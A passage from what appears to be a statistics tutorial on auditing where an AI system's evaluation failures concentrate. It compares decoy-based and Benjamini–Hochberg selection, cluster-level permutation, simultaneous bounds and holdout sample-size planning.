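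The two methods differ more when no slice is real. *Measurement Under Selection* simulated this by shuffling the failures 50,000 times. On the discovery set, JANUS selected at least one slice in 11% of runs for the controlled audit, 10% for MuSiQue and 23% for LongBench v2. Benjamini–Hochberg did so in 5%, 7% and 5%. The holdout check reduced all of these rates, as the table shows. The table's last four columns come from simulations with one real slice that contained half of the items.

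| Audit | False report, JANUS | False report, Benjamini–Hochberg | 5-point gap confirmed | 10-point gap | 15-point gap | Gap confirmed about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 3.3% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

Having too few decoys explains most of the false selections. With 41 slices and 100 decoys, a single slice can pass only if no decoy has as large a gap, since one such decoy would put the estimated false share at 41%. When no slice has a real gap, the 141 measured gaps are roughly draws from one distribution, so the largest belongs to one of the 41 slices about 29% of the time (41/141), close to the observed 23%. With 1,000 decoys, up to two may exceed the slice, and the same argument gives 11%, compared with the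 10% the paper found. An evaluator who can compute exact p-values gains nothing from using decoys instead, and the paper doesn't claim any such gain.

The empty lists for the two benchmarks are weak evidence that no slice has a large gap, because JANUS would have missed a real 15-point gap at least nine times in ten. The simulations used a slice with half of the items, which is the easiest size to compare with the rest, so gaps in slices of other sizes would be harder to detect. More data would help with the larger gaps but not with the smaller ones, because a slice with a true gap of exactly 10 points passes the 10-point minimum only about half the time, however large the holdout set.

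For an isolated fault, Benjamini–Hochberg is nearly as strict as a Bonferroni correction. If only one of 96 cells has a small p-value, that p-value must be below $0.1/96$, or about 0.001. With correlated responses, the bad cell's 20-point gap has a one-sided p-value of about 0.003, so the procedure would not select it.

Overlapping slices have correlated p-values, which could make the procedure invalid. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, prove that it remains valid for 0/1 outcomes in large samples, if the comparison rate is known and no slice is vanishingly small. Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, use Benjamini–Yekutieli, a more cautious version that is valid under any dependence between the p-values but makes the thresholds about five times stricter for 96 slices. They also search for slices in one part of the data and compute the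 p-values in another.

### Shuffling whole clusters

The permutation tests and decoys above treat the items as interchangeable. *Measurement Under Selection* notes that its results don't cover clustered observations. In the running example, shuffling single responses separates the five outcomes of each prompt. The shuffled data then give a standard error of 4.2 points for a cell, but the clustered standard error is 7.2. A two-sided permutation test at the 5% level therefore rejects about 26% of ordinary cells, or 25 of the 96.

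How to shuffle depends on where the slice's property varies:

- If the property is the same for every response to a prompt, as with user group and prompt type, move each prompt's outcomes as one block, as recommended earlier. Prompts with different numbers of responses should swap only with prompts that have the same number.
- If the property varies within a cluster, as when each question has a formal and an informal wording, shuffle the labels within each question.
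- If prompts come from shared templates, move all the outcomes from a template together.

Shuffling whole clusters can leave too few possible arrangements to produce a small p-value. If a slice is one of 20 equal-sized templates, the shuffle can assign it only 20 different sets of outcomes, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.05, however badly the system fails on that template.

These shuffles also remove every main effect, so they test whether failures are related to the slices at all, not whether $\theta_{7,3}$ is zero. If user group 3 had more failures on every prompt type, all twelve of its cells could have high failure rates even if $\theta_{7,3}$ were zero. To test for modifying effects, the evaluator can fit a model with main effects and a random intercept for each prompt, simulate new outcomes from it, and run the whole search on each simulated log. The accuracy of this test depends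 on how well the model fits the data.

### Bounds for every slice in a large family

Cherian and Candès's method lets an evaluator look at the failures before choosing a slice and still report a valid interval. It computes a lower limit for every slice in a declared family, such that in large samples all the limits hold at once with 95% probability. The evaluator can then pick any slice in the family for any reason. The family can be infinite, such as all ranges of prompt length, but it can't be too complex in a technical sense, so it can't include everything that a person or a language model might think of.

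They resample the data many times and record the largest scaled error over all slices in each resample. With their recommended settings, the amount that they subtract from the observed gap works out as

$$c\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n_S}}\;\max\Big(1,\frac{p_*}{n_S/N}\Big)^{3/2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcomes, $c$ comes from the resampling and $p_*$ is a minimum share of the data, 1% in their examples. (They measure a slice against a target such as the overall rate, which is almost the same as the gap when the slice is small.) For slices above the minimum share, this is an ordinary interval with a larger multiplier. For 96 separate cells, $c$ is about 3.3, compared with 1.645 for one cell chosen in advance.

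| Amount subtracted from a cell's gap | Independent items | Correlated responses |
|---|---|---|
| One cell chosen in advance | 7 points | 12 points |
| Any of the 96 cells | 14 points | 24 points |

The evaluator could report that the bad cell's gap is at least 6 points if the items were independent, but with correlated responses the lower limit is below zero. As a slice's share of the items falls below 1%, the limits quickly become useless. For a slice with 10 of the 5,000 items, the last factor in the formula is 11, and the amount subtracted exceeds 300 percentage points.

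The limits are also loose in the paper's own examples. In one simulation, prediction intervals contained the outcome 92.4% of the time in a certain range, but with 400 test points the simultaneous lower limit for that range was 81.1%. The guarantee is also approximate in small samples. With 200 items, limits meant to have a 90% chance of all being correct had an 81% to 87% chance. The method assumes independent items, so an evaluator with clustered data would have to resample whole prompts, which the proofs don't cover.

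When the family of slices has to be chosen from the data, Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data, for example by fitting a regression tree on one part and testing its leaves on the other.

### What to fix before seeing the errors

An evaluator who splits the log can do anything with the discovery half, but must settle the following parts of a varying-coefficient analysis before anyone looks at failures in the holdout half. If the evaluator also wants to interpret p-values or decoy thresholds from the discovery half, they must settle these parts before opening that half.

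Each slice definition should refer only to the prompt or the user, and be clear enough for someone else to apply. "Confusing questions" is so vague that an analyst could include the failures and exclude the successes.

*Measurement Under Selection* splits each numerical property at its median in the discovery set, which is computed without looking at which items failed. Trying several cut-offs and keeping the best one is a hidden search that makes false positives more likely. If prompt length has no effect, testing a cut at each of the three quartiles gives at least one significant result at the 5% level about one time in eight.

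Four coding choices can change what the pliable lasso selects: the baseline group, the centring of the modifiers, the scaling of the columns, and which variables are modifiers. With two options for each, there are 16 possible analyses of the same log.

The data can be used to set the penalty $\lambda$, but only through a rule chosen beforehand. One option is ten-fold cross-validation, with each prompt kept within a single fold and $\lambda$ chosen by the one-standard-error rule. An evaluator who tries several rules until a favoured slice enters the model has enlarged the candidate library without recording it.

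A gap should be reported only if it reaches a minimum size, because with enough items even a one-point gap becomes statistically significant. The minimum should be in percentage points, not log-odds, and should take into account how many items the holdout set will have.

### How large a holdout the bad cell needs

Suppose the combination of user group 3 and prompt type 7 looks faulty in the discovery data, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of confirming it with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The true failure rate is 30% in that cell and about 10% elsewhere, and the rate elsewhere is estimated precisely from almost 5,000 items.

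With one response per prompt, the outcomes are independent, so the binomial distribution gives the exact number of prompts the cell needs, which is 25. Six or more failures would confirm the fault. An ordinary cell reaches six failures 3% of the time, and the bad cell 81% of the time. The table shows how the number of prompts changes with the plan. Its last column shows how large a holdout set drawn at random from all 96 cells would have to be to contain enough prompts from this cell.

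| Plan | Prompts in the cell | Responses in the cell | Prompts in a random holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response per prompt | 25 | 25 | 2,400 |
| Five responses per prompt, correlation 0.5 | About 15 | About 75 | About 1,440 |
| One response, five slices tested | 37 | 37 | About 3,600 |
| One response, true gap of only 10 points | 78 | 78 | About 7,500 |

Only about ten of the 1,000 prompts in the existing log are in the bad cell, so no split of the log can provide this much evidence. Collecting 25 new prompts from that cell is much less work than collecting 2,400 at random. They should be new requests from user group 3, since paraphrases of the prompts that failed would belong to the same clusters as the originals. If the system, the judge or the users may have changed since the first log, the evaluator also needs new prompts from other cells for comparison. That takes about 49 prompts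 inside the cell and 49 outside it, by a normal approximation.

A minimum gap can't replace the test. The planning formula in *Measurement Under Selection* suggests that about 15 independent items in the cell would give an 80% chance of passing a 10-point minimum. But three failures in 15 would be enough to pass, and an ordinary cell has three or more failures 18% of the time.

Planning for a 20-point gap may also be too optimistic, because the gap that drew attention to the cell is probably an overestimate. If the slice came from a clustering tool and only half of its items share the fault, the gap is about 10 points, and confirming it takes 78 prompts instead of 25.
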